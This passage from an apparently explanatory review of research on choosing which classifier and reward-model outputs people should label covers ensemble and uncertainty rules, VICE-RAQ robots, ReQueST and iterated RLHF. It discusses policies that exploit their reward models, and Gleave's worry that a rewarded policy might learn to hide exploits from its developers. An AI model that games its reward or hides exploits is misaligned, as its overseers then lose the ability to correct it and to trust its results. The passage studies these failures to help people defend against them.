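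Halving is fragile, though, because if a person gives the wrong answer at 0.5, every later question falls in the wrong half. With a 5% error rate, the chance of ten correct answers in a row is only 60%, and real labellers will probably do worse as the questions get closer to the borderline. To address this, Langford and his co-authors designed an algorithm, $A^2$, that tolerates arbitrary noise in the labels. They showed that it keeps the exponential saving for cut-offs in several settings that earlier work had studied without noise.

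### When the bad class is a small interval

The advantage disappears if the example changes slightly, so that the bad class occupies one short interval somewhere on the line, with good inputs on both sides. Dasgupta considers this case in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (2005).

Suppose the interval of bad inputs is 0.001 wide and could be in any of 1,000 separate slots. A "good" label rules out one slot but doesn't help the learner choose among the other 999. After 500 labels, the learner has had an even chance of finding the interval, whatever order it checks the slots in. In general, finding the bad class takes about one label per interval-width of the input range. The classifier can't guide the search until someone finds a bad input, because until then "everything is good" fits all the labels.

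A wide interval is easy to find. If a tenth of all inputs are bad, about 30 random labels will include a bad one with 95% probability. Once the learner has one bad input, it can locate both edges by binary search, which takes about 20 labels in total for an accuracy of 0.001. So when the interval is small, nearly all the labels go to finding the first bad input. A good classifier's failures are much more like the small interval than the cut-off.

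Dasgupta's third example offers some hope. The inputs lie on a circle and the bad ones occupy a short arc, which is as hard to find as before. But the unlabelled data also contain a small proportion of points from a second circle, placed so that the same boundary always cuts it exactly in half. Halving works on the second circle, and the two places where the boundary cuts it show where the short arc must be on the original circle. The number of labels falls from about $1/\epsilon$ to about $\log(1/\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is the share of inputs in the arc. However, if the helpful points make up a share $\tau$ of the data, the learner needs a pool of about $1/\tau$ unlabelled examples to get any. Unlabelled text is easy to get, and a search might produce the helpful examples with even less effort, but somebody has to know that they would help.

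A more direct remedy is to get the first bad input from outside the learner. *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues, 2016) analyses a learner that can request searches as well as labels. A search returns a correctly labelled example that every classifier still under consideration gets wrong, or reports that there is none. In the paper's example of a hate-speech filter, a random batch of web text is unlikely to contain any hate speech, but an editor with a search engine can find some in minutes. For a single interval, one example found by search cuts the number of labels needed to reach an error rate of $\epsilon$ from about $1/\epsilon$ to about $\log(1/\epsilon)$. For $k$ separate intervals, the paper's algorithm needs at most $k+\log_2(1/\epsilon)$ searches, which is 15 for five intervals at an error rate of 0.001.

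Some counterexamples are less useful. If the search returns a point at the edge of a misplaced interval, the learner corrects that point and learns nothing about any other. The analysis also assumes that the label is right, which is reasonable when an editor picks an unmistakable case of hate speech.

An exploiting policy can search for failures, but it can't supply the human label. If 8% of its outputs are failures, as in Bukharin and colleagues' basic attack, people have to read about a dozen on average to find the first one. Another 20 labels to find the edges of the weakness bring the total to about 32, compared with as many as 1,000 without the search. Sentences don't lie on a line, so the 20 is only a rough guide. People would label variations on the first failure until they could see how far the weakness extends.

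### Just above the threshold, or at 50%?

Shlegeris made one exception to his no-free-lunch argument, the threshold rule. In his example, the filter accepts a snippet only if the classifier is at least 99% sure it's safe. Labelling snippets that score below 99% can't reveal failures, because the filter rejects them anyway. A calibrated classifier is wrong on 0.9% of the snippets it scores at 99.1% and 0.1% of those it scores at 99.9%, so labelling at 99.1% finds nine times as many failures per label.

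Linda Linsefors objected in the comments that safety in this project is binary, since somebody in the snippet either gets hurt or doesn't. She argued that the classifier's percentage therefore measures its own uncertainty. On her view, training should use labels for snippets scored at 50%, because those labels remove the most uncertainty.

Gwern replied that the aim is to make fewer errors at the threshold, not to maximise information. If training moves an injurious snippet from 50% safe to 0%, the filter rejects it either way. If training moves one from 99.1% to 98.9%, the filter stops accepting it, which removes a failure. Linsefors answered that a label at 50% still helps the classifier learn to tell good from bad in general, which she thought mattered more. Also, half of the snippets at 50% are safe, and the filter is rejecting them.

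The numbers for a calibrated classifier show how far apart the two aims are.

| Classifier's score for "safe" | Failures found per 1,000 labels | Information in each label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 | 1 bit |
| 99.1% | 9 | 0.074 bits |
| 99.9% | 1 | 0.011 bits |

The last column measures what a label says about its own snippet. A developer cares about how the label changes the filter's decisions on all the other snippets. If $F$ is the share of accepted outputs that are failures, with the amount of rejected safe text held fixed, then the value of labelling $x$ is

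$$V(x)=F_{\text{now}}-\mathbb E_y\big[F_{\text{after training on }(x,y)}\big]$$

where $y$ is the answer a person would give, which nobody knows yet. Computing this would mean retraining the classifier for every candidate and each possible answer, and measuring a tiny failure rate every time. Both rules are cheap substitutes for it.

Gwern is right about the snippet at 50%, but leaves out how labelling it affects other snippets. If the classifier learns from one label at 50% that dropping a baby is an injury, it may also raise its injury score for a dozen similar sentences that it had been accepting. This is likely early in training, when the classifier has large gaps, so Linsefors's rule is probably better then. The rule also requires that the classifier's uncertainty come from ignorance. That looks roughly true of Redwood's ordinary snippets, where labellers disagreed only 0.39% of the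 time.

Later on, the classifier has usually learned most of what it can about accepted cases from its uncertain ones. The developer then wants failures to count or train on, and Shlegeris's rule finds more of them per hour than randomly labelling accepted snippets. The rule depends on the classifier being well calibrated near the threshold, and his early classifier was not. Neither side offered data. Shlegeris mentioned that Redwood had tried several active learning strategies, but he gave no results for them in the post.

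His rule also finds failures with few human labels, but it may not find most of them. Suppose the classifier gives 1,000 accepted snippets a score of 99.1% each and another 100,000 a score of 99.9%. If those scores are accurate, the smaller group contains about 9 failures and the larger one about 100. If the classifier is overconfident, the larger group may contain far more, and neither rule would send any of them to a person.

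### Confident mistakes

Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, call an error a "known unknown" if the model had low confidence and an "unknown unknown" if it had high confidence. They imagine a classifier trained on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Colour separates the two perfectly, so the classifier may learn only colour, in which case it will confidently call a white dog a cat.

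Uncertainty sampling never picks the white dog. An ensemble may also miss it, because every member trained on those pictures can learn the same shortcut. Even the distance rule may miss it if the distances are computed from the classifier's internal activity, where a white dog could be very close to a white cat.

Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011), in *Beat the Machine*, complained that the usual selection rules "look exactly where we don't want to look". They worked on filters that keep advertisements off objectionable web pages. Fewer than one page in 1,000 contains hate speech, so if a filter is right 95% of the time, somebody has to read about 20,000 random pages to find one page of hate speech that it missed. About 1,000 of those pages will be harmless ones that the filter wrongly flagged.

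The researchers instead paid people to find the filter's misses. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk submitted web addresses and earned up to 50 cents for each page that trusted judges confirmed the filter had misclassified, with more for errors the filter had made confidently. The workers acted as an exploiting policy, and the judges supplied the labels that an automated policy lacks. The workers also engaged in a form of reward hacking. In an early version, they mostly submitted harmless pages that the filter had flagged, since those were much easier to find, and some submitted random addresses and insisted that the filter was wrong. The researchers had to split the task in two and reject the easy errors automatically.

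In the final version, the hate-speech filter misclassified 27% of the pages workers submitted, compared with 9% of pages in a random sample spread evenly over its confidence scores. For an adult-content filter, the figures were just over 25% and 16%. In about a quarter of the errors that workers found, the filter had been fully confident that the page was harmless. The errors also seemed to form coherent groups, because a new model could learn to classify them.

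The percentages make the method look slightly better than it is, because finding a page takes longer than judging one, and workers saw the filter's classification before deciding whether to submit. But the confident errors are valuable, since a rule that prioritised pages with uncertain classifications would have found almost none of them.

Lakkaraju and colleagues automate the search, using people only for labels. Their method takes the inputs that the classifier confidently accepts and groups them by their features and confidence scores. It labels one input from each group, and after that always draws from the group $i$ with the highest value of

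$$\bar u_t(i)+b_t(i)$$

where $\bar u_t(i)$ is the average payoff from the group so far, counting 1 for each error found and subtracting a labelling cost, and $b_t(i)$ is a bonus for groups that it has sampled little. Recent labels count for more, because a group runs out of errors as people find them.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 confidently accepted snippets are failures. Random labelling finds one failure per 100 labels. If the snippets are divided into 50 equal groups and all the failures fall in one group, half of that group's 200 snippets are failures. The method will need about 100 labels to find the first failure, and can then find nearly one for every two labels. If the failures are spread evenly across the groups, every group has a 1% failure rate and grouping doesn't help.

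Lakkaraju and colleagues assume that confident errors cluster and that the available features can tell the clusters apart. They acknowledge that no method would beat a blind search without this assumption. White dogs meet it if colour and nose shape are among the features. It is less clear that missed injuries do, because a dropped baby, a gunshot with "the effect that you'd expect" and a spell that succeeds have little in common except that the classifier accepted them.

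### Rules that did no better than chance

The best-known test of these rules on language models, by Gleave and Irving (2022) in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, had disappointing results. They trained reward models to predict which of two summaries of a Reddit post people had preferred. They had nearly 93,000 comparisons with hidden labels, and each rule could reveal 4,096 of those labels. At each step, the rule selected one of 16 random comparisons.

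In tests with a 417-million-parameter model and five training runs per rule, none of three rules for choosing which comparisons to label did significantly better than random choice. The first rule was uncertainty sampling. The other two used an ensemble. One picked the comparison with the highest variance, and the other, Thompson sampling, chose a member of the ensemble at random and picked the comparison to which that member gave the highest reward.

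They blame uncertainty sampling's poor results on aleatoric uncertainty. People often disagree about which of two summaries is better, so the comparisons the model scores nearest 50% tend to be ones where the human label is close to random. The ensemble should have avoided this problem, and a further experiment shows why it didn't. They trained a model on all the human labels and treated its predictions as the truth, so they knew the true uncertainty of each answer. Then they trained ensembles on part of that model's output and checked whether the members disagreed most where they were most wrong. The correlation was 0.25 with three members and peaked at 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most 13% of the variation in error.

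They suspect the members were too alike. Each one started from the same pretrained language model, with a new random final layer, and was trained on a different random half of the data. Starting from a pretrained model greatly reduces the number of labels needed, but it also makes the members more likely to give the same answers, including wrong ones. This fits a later finding by Bukharin and colleagues that disagreement is not very informative about a generator's ordinary answers but is much more informative about adversarial ones.

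The experiment also left little room for any rule to improve on choosing examples at random, because a model of the same size trained on all the labels agreed with people only 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Gleave and Irving add that their rules could only pick from existing summaries, and that new pairs written for the purpose might have been more informative.

A selection rule can improve an image classifier's ordinary accuracy but hurt its robustness. *Robust Active Learning* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2021) tested 11 selection rules on four datasets, training each network on images altered to mislead it. Some rules gave up to 8% higher accuracy than random choice on unaltered images, but every rule did worse than random on altered ones. The researchers attributed this to bias, because a rule that keeps picking the most uncertain images produces a training set that no longer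 resembles the full dataset. They designed a rule that picks images with the same spread of uncertainty as the full dataset, and it was the only one to beat random choice on robustness, by 3.8%.

### Preference data in 2025 and 2026

Newer studies use much better models, and their results are mixed. Most replace human labellers with a strong language model or reward model, so they measure how many labels the rules save rather than how well the rules work with human labellers.

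*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule for choosing training pairs in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on compared answers without a separate reward model. The rule selected the prompts on which the model's answers were most uncertain, then the pairs of answers with the largest predicted difference in quality. It gave no consistent gain over random pairs and made each round of selection and training take about 20 times as long. However, it helped one weak model, Gemma-2B, which sometimes collapsed in training. In one setting, the model's average score on seven standard tests fell by 9.6 points with random pairs and varied enormously between runs, but hardly changed with chosen pairs. The experiments covered only this rule and models of up to 7 billion parameters.

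Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, got large gains from a similar preference for unequal pairs. For each prompt they collected answers from 30 language models, and an ensemble estimated each answer's quality with an upper and a lower bound. Let $\overline P(a\succ b)$ be the highest plausible probability that answer $a$ beats answer $b$, and $\underline P(a\succ b)$ the lowest. A rule called InfoMax picks the pair with the most uncertain outcome, and their own DeltaUCB picks the pair where one answer might win by the most:

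$$\text{InfoMax: }\arg\max_{a\ne b}\ \overline P(a\succ b)-\underline P(a\succ b)\qquad\quad \text{DeltaUCB: }\arg\max_{a\ne b}\ \overline P(a\succ b)$$

The researchers used the resulting data to fine-tune a language model and to train a reward model. The table gives the improvement over the starting model. They treat differences below 0.008 for fine-tuning and 0.02 for reward models as noise.

| How the pair was chosen | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
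| --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain outcome (InfoMax) | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two answers that both look best (DTS) | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Small model against large model, no label (DeltaQwen) | 0.137 | 0.100 |

Selecting pairs by uncertainty alone did worse than random selection for fine-tuning, and its lead for reward models is within the noise. DeltaUCB and a related method did much better. Models fine-tuned on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen with these methods outperformed those trained on 60,000 random pairs. Reward models needed about 40,000 of the chosen pairs to match training on a full dataset selected without active learning.

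Surprisingly, the best pairs to label are ones whose outcome the ensemble can often guess. Melikidze and colleagues explain that a clear difference gives a cleaner training signal than a close call between two good answers. The last row of the table supports this for fine-tuning. DeltaQwen uses no labels because it treats a large model's answer as better than a small one's, and it produced the best fine-tuned model. The choice of answers in each pair mattered there. For the reward model, which is the classifier here, the same data were worse than random pairs.

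*ActiveDPO* (2025) gives a reason why labelling large predicted gaps may help less as training continues. Early predictions are often wrong, so labelling a large gap may correct a serious mistake. Later predictions are mostly right, and the labels only confirm them. The paper also found that data chosen for one language model could suit another poorly. Its researchers expect all selection rules to perform about the same when labels are very noisy.

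A preference for large gaps helped Melikidze and colleagues but not Oh and colleagues, and one likely reason is that their candidate pools differed. Oh and colleagues drew every candidate from the model they were training, so the answers to a prompt were probably similar in quality. Melikidze and colleagues used a pool from 30 models of very different sizes, which contained larger differences to select from.

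Some selection rules do work on ordinary pools. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), reward models trained on pairs chosen by the paper's rule were better at picking the best of eight answers to new prompts than models trained on pairs chosen by rival rules. Their lead over D-optimal design, a classical statistical method for choosing informative measurements, was smaller. Two other reward models judged the answers, so this result also depends on automated judgement.

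### Asking where two models conflict

Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Misalignment*, propose a rule that needs no ensemble. It compares the reward model with the generator and sends people the answers on which the two conflict. For an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, the conflict score is

$$\left|\frac{R(x,y)-\mu_R}{\sigma_R}-\frac{\log G(y\mid x)-\mu_G}{\sigma_G}\right|$$

where $R$ is the reward, $G$ is the generator's probability of writing the answer, and each $\mu$ and $\sigma$ is the average and standard deviation over a sample of answers to the same prompt. If the reward is two standard deviations above average and the log-probability one below, the score is 3. An exploiting policy's outputs would often score highly, since the policy looks for text that the classifier likes and the generator seldom writes.

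A second measure, the Kendall tau, compares how the two models rank all the sampled answers to a prompt. It is the number of answer pairs the models rank in the same order, minus the number they rank in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Eight answers make 28 pairs, so 10 agreements and 18 disagreements give a tau of −0.29. The method sends a prompt's answers for labelling if tau is low and the average conflict score is high.

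To test this, they gave the generator and the reward model different blind spots. They trained the generator on seven categories of harm and the reward model on eight, with one in common. After retraining, they scored the generator's answers with a stronger reward model, where lower scores mean safer answers. Training without new labels scored 3.92, labelling randomly chosen examples scored −0.64, and labelling the same number of conflicts scored −2.90. On a helpfulness task, where higher is better, the scores were −2.32, 1.03 and 3.36 in the same order.

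These are some of the strongest results for any selection rule here, but the experiments involved no people. The stronger reward model supplied both the labels and the final scores, which favours the method, although labels from GPT-4o led to similar results. The figures come from the strictest cut-offs for conflict, which also sent the fewest answers for labelling. As the cut-offs tightened, scores also improved with random samples of the same size, from 2.27 to −0.64 on the safety task, so the better targeting that Liu and colleagues credit can't explain all of the improvement. Answer length also biases the conflict score. Long answers have lower probabilities than short ones, so a reward model that favours long answers will seem to conflict with the generator more than it does.

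A developer who distrusted every answer on which the models conflict, as the no-free-lunch argument allows, would need no labels but would distrust some good answers. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to hide violent acts from the police, and the answer suggests finding other ways to deal with anger. In another, a user asks how to dump toxic chemicals unseen, and the answer explains how. The generator gave both answers a low probability, and the reward model gave both a high reward, 3.48 and 3.91. The high reward was right for the advice about anger but wrong for the answer about chemicals, because the reward model had never trained on environmental harm. The conflict score doesn't distinguish the two answers, so a human label is useful here, and a person can provide it in seconds.

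The rule assumes that the models are safe where they agree. Liu and colleagues justify this assumption by starting from a strong generator. Like Adv-RM, the rule can miss errors that both models share.

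## What happens when an exploiting policy chooses what people label?

Most selection rules choose from inputs that already exist, whereas an exploiting policy produces new inputs but can't label them. A developer can combine the two in a loop:

1. Train a policy to get high scores from the classifier.
2. Show people some of its outputs and record their judgements.
3. Retrain the classifier with the new labels.
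4. Train the policy against the new classifier, and repeat.

A 2018 research agenda on training agents with learned reward models proposed a version of this loop. Agents would look for weaknesses in the reward model, as a red team does, and the user would review the failures they found and add them to the training data. The agenda also described an Atari experiment without this feedback, in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent against it. The agent's reward from the model kept rising while its actual game score collapsed, and there was no new feedback to correct the reward model.

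According to the agenda, reviewing failures takes extra labels, perhaps more than developers can provide, but some robots have learned with only a few dozen labels.

### Asking about the states that look best

Singh and colleagues taught robots using rewards from a classifier trained on images of the finished task. They compared a fixed classifier with three ways of updating it while the robots learned.

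VICE, a method from 2018, uses no human labels beyond the initial images of success. It counts every state the robot visits as a failure and keeps retraining the classifier. If the robot finds a pose that fools the classifier, that pose soon appears among the failures and its score falls. The robot's real successes also count as failures, but the form of the classifier partly allows for this:

$$D(s,a)=\frac{e^{f(s)}}{e^{f(s)}+\pi(a\mid s)}$$

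Here $D$ is the estimated probability that state $s$ and action $a$ came from the user's examples rather than from the robot, $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the robot's probability of choosing that action, and $f(s)$ is the score used as the reward. When the robot becomes more likely to choose an action, $D$ falls even if $f$ stays the same. In theory, $f$ therefore settles at the logarithm of the probability of success, despite the wrong labels. VICE usually needed around 50,000 example images for tasks learned from a camera, and millions of steps of practice. Singh and colleagues adapted it to reuse old experience so it could run on a real robot.

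RAQ, short for reinforcement learning with active queries, relies on a person instead. The robot practises for a fixed number of steps, and the system then shows the user the state with the highest score since the last question:

$$k=\arg\max_t\ \log p(\text{success}\mid s_t)$$

The user says whether the image shows success. The system adds the answer to the training data, updates the classifier and resumes practice. It doesn't use the unlabelled states to train the classifier, so the classifier learns from barely 0.1% of the data the robot collects.

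VICE-RAQ counts every visited state as a failure and also asks the user whether the highest-scoring one is a success. If the user says yes, the system adds the state to the examples of success. If the user says no, it adds nothing, because the state already counts as a failure.

In RAQ, a "no" corrects a false report of success. VICE-RAQ treats everything the robot does as a failure by default, so only a "yes" adds information, by correcting that default.

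A few such corrections can have a large effect. Suppose the user starts with 80 images of success and confirms 20 more, while the robot visits 6,200 states. If training draws equally from the successes and the failures, each confirmed state appears with a success label 62 times as often as with a failure label. Similar successes that the user never judged still count as failures, though, and they become more common as the robot improves.

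### Why the most uncertain states were less useful

Singh and colleagues first tried asking people to label the states the classifier was least certain about, but this didn't work very well. They give two reasons. First, failures are easy to collect, and labeling an uncertain state often just adds another. Second, only a high-scoring state can be a false positive, the kind of error that misleads the robot.

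These errors matter more because they earn the robot a higher reward. A state scored at 50% earns $\log 0.5$, or −0.69, while a state scored at 99% earns −0.01. If the 99% score is wrong, training still pushes the robot towards that state, and correcting the 50% score may do little to stop it.

Shlegeris's threshold rule is nearly the opposite, since it favours labelling outputs that the classifier only just accepts. His rule suits ordinary outputs, where a calibrated classifier is wrong least often when it is most confident. A policy that seeks high scores can destroy that calibration.

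Suppose that one in 100 of a robot's random movements ends in success, one in 10,000 ends in a pose that merely looks like success, and the classifier scores both at 99%. Among random movements, a score of 99% is right 99% of the time. But if the misleading pose is easier to reach, a robot trained to maximize the score may go there on nearly every attempt. Nearly all its top scores will then be wrong, which makes them the ones most worth checking.

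### What the robots learned

Singh and colleagues tested each method on three tasks with a real robot arm. The user supplied 80 images of success per task, and the robot practised for 90 minutes to 4 hours. Each success rate comes from 10 trials, and only the methods that ask the user questions have a question count.

| Task | Questions | VICE-RAQ | RAQ | VICE | Fixed classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
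| Pushing a mug onto a coaster | 25 | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Draping a cloth over a box | 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Putting a book on a shelf | 75 | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

These results are impressive for so few answers, but ten trials leave plenty of uncertainty. A robot with a true success rate of 75% would succeed in all ten about 6% of the time.

The ranking of RAQ and VICE is especially doubtful. VICE never succeeded at pushing the real mug. In a simulated version of the task, however, it succeeded in all five training runs, while RAQ succeeded in only some. Both methods varied a lot from run to run. VICE-RAQ was much steadier, and it reached nearly 100% success in every run of the simulated door task. The case for combining the two methods is therefore stronger than for using either one alone.

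A robot's success also depends on how easily it can find the goal, as well as on whether its classifier is right. The simulated tests included a reward that was always correct but appeared only when the robot succeeded. On the two harder tasks, opening a door and picking up a ball, robots trained with this reward failed in most runs. A learned classifier can help by giving partial credit for getting close. Singh and colleagues encouraged this by training the classifier on blends of two images, with the labels blended in the same proportions. Their results therefore don't measure how many classifier failures the questions removed.

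The study also reports no version in which the user judged randomly chosen states, so we don't know how much choosing the top-scoring ones helps. It probably helps a lot in VICE-RAQ, where only a "yes" is useful. If 1% of visited states are successes, 25 randomly chosen states have only a 22% chance of including at least one success.

### Asking about behaviour that never happened

RAQ's queries can cover only places the robot has been. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced ReQueST, which removes this limit by using queries about imagined behaviour. The 2018 agenda had suggested something similar but warned that users might not understand the imagined scenes. Two people worked on both the agenda and ReQueST.

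ReQueST begins with a model of the environment, usually learned from random behaviour, that can predict what follows from any action. It then searches for the imagined sequence of states and actions $\tau$ that maximises

$$J(\tau)+\lambda\log p(\tau)$$

where $p(\tau)$ is the probability that the environment model gives to the sequence, $J(\tau)$ estimates how useful its labels would be, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for being unrealistic. The user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. An ensemble of four classifiers trains on these labels, and its average prediction determines the reward.

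ReQueST uses four versions of $J$, each of which generates its own type of question:

- Sequences on which the four classifiers disagree most, because their labels are likely to change the reward model.
- Sequences with the highest predicted reward, which may expose behaviour that the model overrates. These are the closest to an exploiting policy's outputs.
- Sequences with the lowest predicted reward, which supply examples of unsafe behaviour that the agent would rarely show.
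- Sequences unlike anything the user has labelled, which help early on, when the model's estimates of its own uncertainty are poor.

### The trap that no agent visited

Reddy and colleagues built a simple test of whether such questions could reveal a hidden danger. An agent moves around a square map with sides of length 1. During training it starts in the bottom left corner, with the goal just up and to the right and a trap much further away, towards the top right. After training it starts in the top right corner and has to get around the trap to reach the goal.

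Ordinary exploration is very unlikely to reveal the trap. The agent moves at most 0.01 per step for at most 1,000 steps, so random movement typically leaves it within about 0.3 of its starting point. A reward-seeking agent heads for the goal and has no reason to continue towards the trap. When the questions came only from these two kinds of behaviour, the reward model learned nothing about the trap. The agents trained on it never completed the task from the new starting point, and 75% ended up in the trap.

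ReQueST could present any position for labelling, as though the agent had jumped there in a single step. Its reward model correctly classified every unsafe state in the test data, and the resulting agent never entered the trap.

The questions also exposed a mistake before any agent could exploit it. The initial examples showed the agent moving up and to the right until it reached the goal, and the reward model wrongly extrapolated that going further was better. The first high-reward questions were therefore in the top right corner of the map. The user labelled these positions neutral, and after a few more questions the high-reward ones were inside the goal. The low-reward questions were concentrated in the trap, and the most uncertain ones ended up around the edges of the goal and the trap.

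### How much did the search contribute?

Much of ReQueST's advantage on the map came from being able to ask about any position. When Reddy and colleagues asked about random positions instead, the reward model also learned the task, but more slowly. That makes sense on a small, flat map, where random positions soon include some inside the trap. ReQueST had a much clearer lead over random questions in a car-racing game, where each question was a 50-step drive and random actions presumably produced few useful drives.

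ReQueST also depends on what its environment model contains. In a third test, the initial labels covered only handwritten digits from 5 to 9, and the classifier then had to recognise 0 to 4. The environment model had been trained on images of all ten digits, so ReQueST could generate a 3 and ask the user to label it. It would have had much more trouble doing this if the model had been trained without any 3s. For the map, the researchers wrote the rule for movement by hand. In both tests, the environment model could generate cases that were missing from the labelled data, and the user provided the correct labels for them.

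Reddy and colleagues removed each type of question in turn to see which ones mattered. On the map, the reward model got worse only when they removed the uncertain questions. Uncertain questions also helped with the digits. Novel questions helped there at first but later hurt, because they kept showing similar-looking images. In the racing game, the low-reward questions mattered most, since they showed the car leaving the road, which seldom turns up without a deliberate search.

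High-reward questions were therefore not the most useful type in any test, and the digit test didn't use them. This seems to conflict with Singh and colleagues' finding that high-scoring states made good questions and uncertain states made poor ones.

The two studies measured different things. In the map test, Reddy and colleagues counted how many positions from all over the map the model classified correctly. An error at the edge of the trap counted as much as one that would attract an agent, and labeling positions the model is uncertain about works well for correcting edge errors. Singh and colleagues wanted the robot to finish its task, for which the errors that attract it matter most. The studies also differed in how they estimated uncertainty. ReQueST used disagreement within an ensemble, while Singh and colleagues used a single classifier's score. Developers may reasonably ask for different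 labels depending on whether they want an accurate classifier or a well-behaved policy.

### Realistic questions and simulated users

The best setting for the realism penalty depended on the task. An intermediate penalty worked best for the digits, while restricting questions to what was possible under the environment model worked best for the racing game. The map task required having no penalty, but the researchers had designed it to, and they tested only the two extremes, no penalty and complete realism.

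In the racing game, the sequences made no sense to a viewer even under a heavy penalty, so the researchers had to start each imagined drive from a real recorded state and restrict what could follow. An exploiting policy for text has the same problem when it drifts into gibberish, and the usual penalty for departing from the generator serves the same purpose as $\lambda$.

All of ReQueST's users were simulated by a program, which took its labels for the map and the racing game from the true reward function. Real people get tired and may not be able to judge a strange scene at all, so these experiments probably underestimate the problems that unrealistic questions cause. The experiments also used only three random seeds per method.

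ReQueST had an advantage only when conditions changed after training or when unsafe states were rare in ordinary behaviour. When the researchers tested the digit and map models under training conditions, ReQueST did no better than asking people about real behaviour, and sometimes did worse. If a developer expects a classifier to receive only familiar inputs, people's time may be better spent labelling those.

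### Rolling the policy back

In VICE-RAQ, the policy that misleads the classifier is also the one the developer wants to use. After each correction, it continues training with whatever habits it has picked up. Adam Gleave, who co-wrote the papers on adversarial policies for simulated robots and Go, proposed separating the two roles in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), a post for the research organisation FAR AI. He suggested periodically returning the policy to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy) and retraining it with the current reward model.

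The reward model would no longer have to resist every attack the first time, as long as the same attack didn't work twice. Gleave also suggested comparing the policies trained on the earlier and later reward models, since a large difference might reveal an exploit.

In the comments, Gleave described a more specific version, in which a developer trains a policy on the current reward model, collects human feedback on that policy, rolls it back to the last checkpoint, and trains it again on the updated reward model. The developer could do this once per checkpoint or repeat it until people approved of the result. The discarded policy is effectively an exploiting policy, because only the labels people gave its outputs are kept.

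Gleave expected this to need many more labels than ordinary training. Let $h$ be the chance that a round of training produces an exploit, and suppose that people always notice and that $h$ stays the same. The average number of rounds needed to get past one checkpoint is then

$$\frac{1}{1-h}$$

which is 2 if half of the rounds produce an exploit and 10 if 90% do. In practice, each correction should lower $h$, so the real number could be smaller. Gleave thought that the slowdown would be a useful measure of how unreliable the reward model was.

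The scheme works only if people notice the exploits. If a policy uses an exploit in 1% of its outputs and people check 100 of them, there is a 37% chance that they see no example of it. With $e$ as the chance of missing an exploit, the share of approved policies that contain one is

$$\frac{he}{he+1-h}$$

With $h$ at 90% and $e$ at 37%, that share is 77%. Checking 500 outputs per round instead of 100 reduces $e$ to 0.7% and the share to about 6%. So the scheme's safety depends heavily on how many labels people can provide. If an exploit also fools the people labeling, more labels may not help.

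### A safety gain or only a matter of labels?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in the comments under Gleave's post that an easily fooled reward model mainly means that training needs more labels. He was discussing reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of training language models against a reward model. In online RLHF, developers keep collecting judgements of the policy's latest outputs. In his view, the reward model only needs to be mostly right about what the current policy produces, and each new batch of labels allows a little more training before the next correction.

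He added that RLHF already seemed to need few enough labels, and that larger models seemed to need even fewer. If a policy exploited its reward model, he expected the result to be harmless, and he expected companies to fix it because it would be commercially embarrassing. He therefore asked what safety benefit rolling back could have besides its effect on the number of labels.

Gleave accepted that enough rounds of feedback would probably produce an accurate reward model, but he thought the number of rounds might be enormous. He contrasted a case where the number of labels needed grows in proportion to the size of the problem with one where it grows exponentially. For example, suppose an exploit can use any combination of 20 tricks. Twenty labels may be enough if the reward model learns about each trick separately, but about a million are needed if people have to correct every combination.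 Gleave also said that developers find collecting fresh labels a nuisance, so exploits may develop faster than people can respond.

His main worry, though, was that once training had rewarded a policy for bad behaviour, part of the policy might be working against its developers. Later corrections might remove that part or train it to hide better. Rolling back would avoid the problem by discarding the policy that had received the bad reward.

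The two resumed the discussion in July 2023 under *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023). Gleave now mostly agreed with Greenblatt that in ordinary RLHF the problem was equivalent to needing more labels. At worst, he wrote, the policy would move from one exploit to another, which would make it useless but probably not very dangerous. Greenblatt still doubted that occasional training on exploits would have much effect on a policy's behaviour elsewhere. Gleave thought either outcome was possible, and said unreliable reward models would concern him even if developers restarted the policy after every update.

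They still disagreed mostly about how many labels future systems would need and about tasks too complex for people to judge. On such tasks, people can't correct the reward model by looking at what the policy does, whether or not the developer rolls it back.

Singh and colleagues never rolled back their robots' policies, and VICE-RAQ still succeeded in all its trials, which gives Greenblatt's view some support. But a robot that moves a mug has little opportunity to learn anything as subtle as hiding an exploit, so these results are weak evidence about Gleave's main worry.

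### Repeated rounds with language models

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) provides more direct evidence on restarting. It studied repeated rounds of retraining the reward model and then the policy. According to the paper, developers first adopted this approach because reward models were unreliable at high scores, where they had too few labelled examples. Labelling an optimised policy's outputs helps to fill that gap.

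The policies exploited their reward models less as the rounds went on, as Greenblatt's argument predicts. Restarting from the original policy in each round was a robust choice, but it limited how far training could improve the policy. The benefit of restarting also gives Gleave's proposal some support, because restarting would have helped little if policies could easily unlearn the errors they learned from an earlier reward model. The experiments concern ordinary overoptimisation, so they can't show whether a policy would learn to conceal its exploits.

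The improvement from each round also shrank. If every round uses the same number of labels, a gain of the same size takes more labels each time, and at some point those labels will be more useful elsewhere.

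## Does training on the failures found make a classifier more reliable?

In its injury project, Redwood attacked a classifier, had people label the results, and retrained the classifier on them. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* reported modest gains, but the team later decided that even these had made the classifier look more reliable than it was.

### Three attacks on the injury classifier

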